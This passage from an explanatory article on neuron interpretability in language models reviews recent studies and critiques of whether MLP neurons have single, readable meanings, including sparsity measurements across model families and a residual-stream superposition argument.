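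Cammarata generally explains such mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either sequence of letters. He also attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to the model's design. After he changed the architecture but not the size or the training images, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, instead of neurons with unrelated meanings.

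*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, by contrast, found that neuron-based explanations of AlexNet, another early image classifier, were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components. Cammarata could reply that the two results do not directly conflict because AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

### How many neurons have one job?

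Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

He calls the new audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on the chosen thresholds, since including weaker activations brings in more meanings. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent exceptions were errors of the tool, which looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was predicting "boat". These corrections are reasonable, but a judge who looks hard enough for a connection will often find one. A useful control would be to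 mix examples from two random neurons and measure how often a judge calls them related.

Part of the disagreement is about what "monosemantic" means. Researchers use several tests, and the same unit can pass one and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, whether a short description fits it, and whether it plays one causal role.

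*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes "John" to two unrelated answers, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs have little in common, but its output is the same in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

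Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the model's output and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. These results support interpreting neurons by their effects, but they don't rule out that a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

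### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, and Tigges had earlier helped write SAELens. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

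They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are truly polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Using random text makes the test easy, since a description such as "American states" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

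In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. Where the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that the method could possibly have repaired. The descriptions also let a language model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that a neuron's strong activations can often be predicted from a short description. They provide less evidence about weaker activations, which matter little individually but may matter in combination.

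### Larger models need more neurons

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed on each token still rose, because larger models have so many more neurons.

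| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that the 7.8 percent figure for Goodfire's model omits the neurons of a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues had left this expert untouched. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

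Routers can make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so its strongest activations fall on fewer kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on the token's identity.

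A neuron can have one clear job even if 286,000 neurons are needed at once, so these measurements do not refute Cammarata. They do show that a set of labelled neurons is far from an explanation of one prediction. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, but that count is not directly comparable because the SAEs covered one layer and left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. The small neuron circuits from Transluce concern a single task, whereas predicting ordinary text takes many abilities together.

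### Replies and interests

Critics responded to the essay before the technical results came out. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting, but it didn't significantly change his view of the field's prospects.

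The November experiments partly answer Potts because they test the hunch quantitatively. They do little to answer Hilton, because labelling parts doesn't explain how they produce behaviour. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata and Tigges work, has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had built an earlier product on SAEs, so the new position also goes against its past investment. Outsiders can check many of the claims on open models, as the 23-model study did. Neuronpedia also returned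 to neurons, its original subject, and listed 8.6 million of them from nine models in November 2026.

### Readable neurons and the residual stream

Even if every MLP neuron had one clear meaning, the residual stream would still need explaining. Ignoring constant terms, the stream at any depth is

x = x₀ + (attention outputs) + Σ_n a_n w_n

where x₀ is the token's starting vector, a_n is a neuron's activation and w_n is the vector it writes. Someone who has recorded every neuron can list the terms of the last sum. But the attention outputs are not neurons, and the next layer receives only the total.

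Suppose a stream has two dimensions, and three perfectly readable neurons write along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first two are active, each with strength 1, the stream holds (0.5, 0.87). If only the third is active, with strength −1, the stream holds the same vector. No later component can distinguish these two cases, even though each neuron is unambiguous. Real streams have thousands of dimensions, but the MLPs that write to them have far more neurons, and the architecture gives the stream no preferred axes.

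Linsefors (2026) takes a similar position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that compression everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also has a greater need for compression. As further evidence, she notes that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. That count depends on the method finding the right parts, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test.

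On this view, neurons are the most direct alternative to transcoders and to SAEs trained on MLP activations, such as the one in Anthropic's 2023 study. They do not replace an SAE on the residual stream, which has to describe the combined output of attention heads and many MLPs. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps its meaning across layers could help by giving researchers a large set of directions in the stream with known meanings. Researchers would still have to work out which of those directions are present in a given vector, which is the sparse coding problem that SAEs were built to solve.
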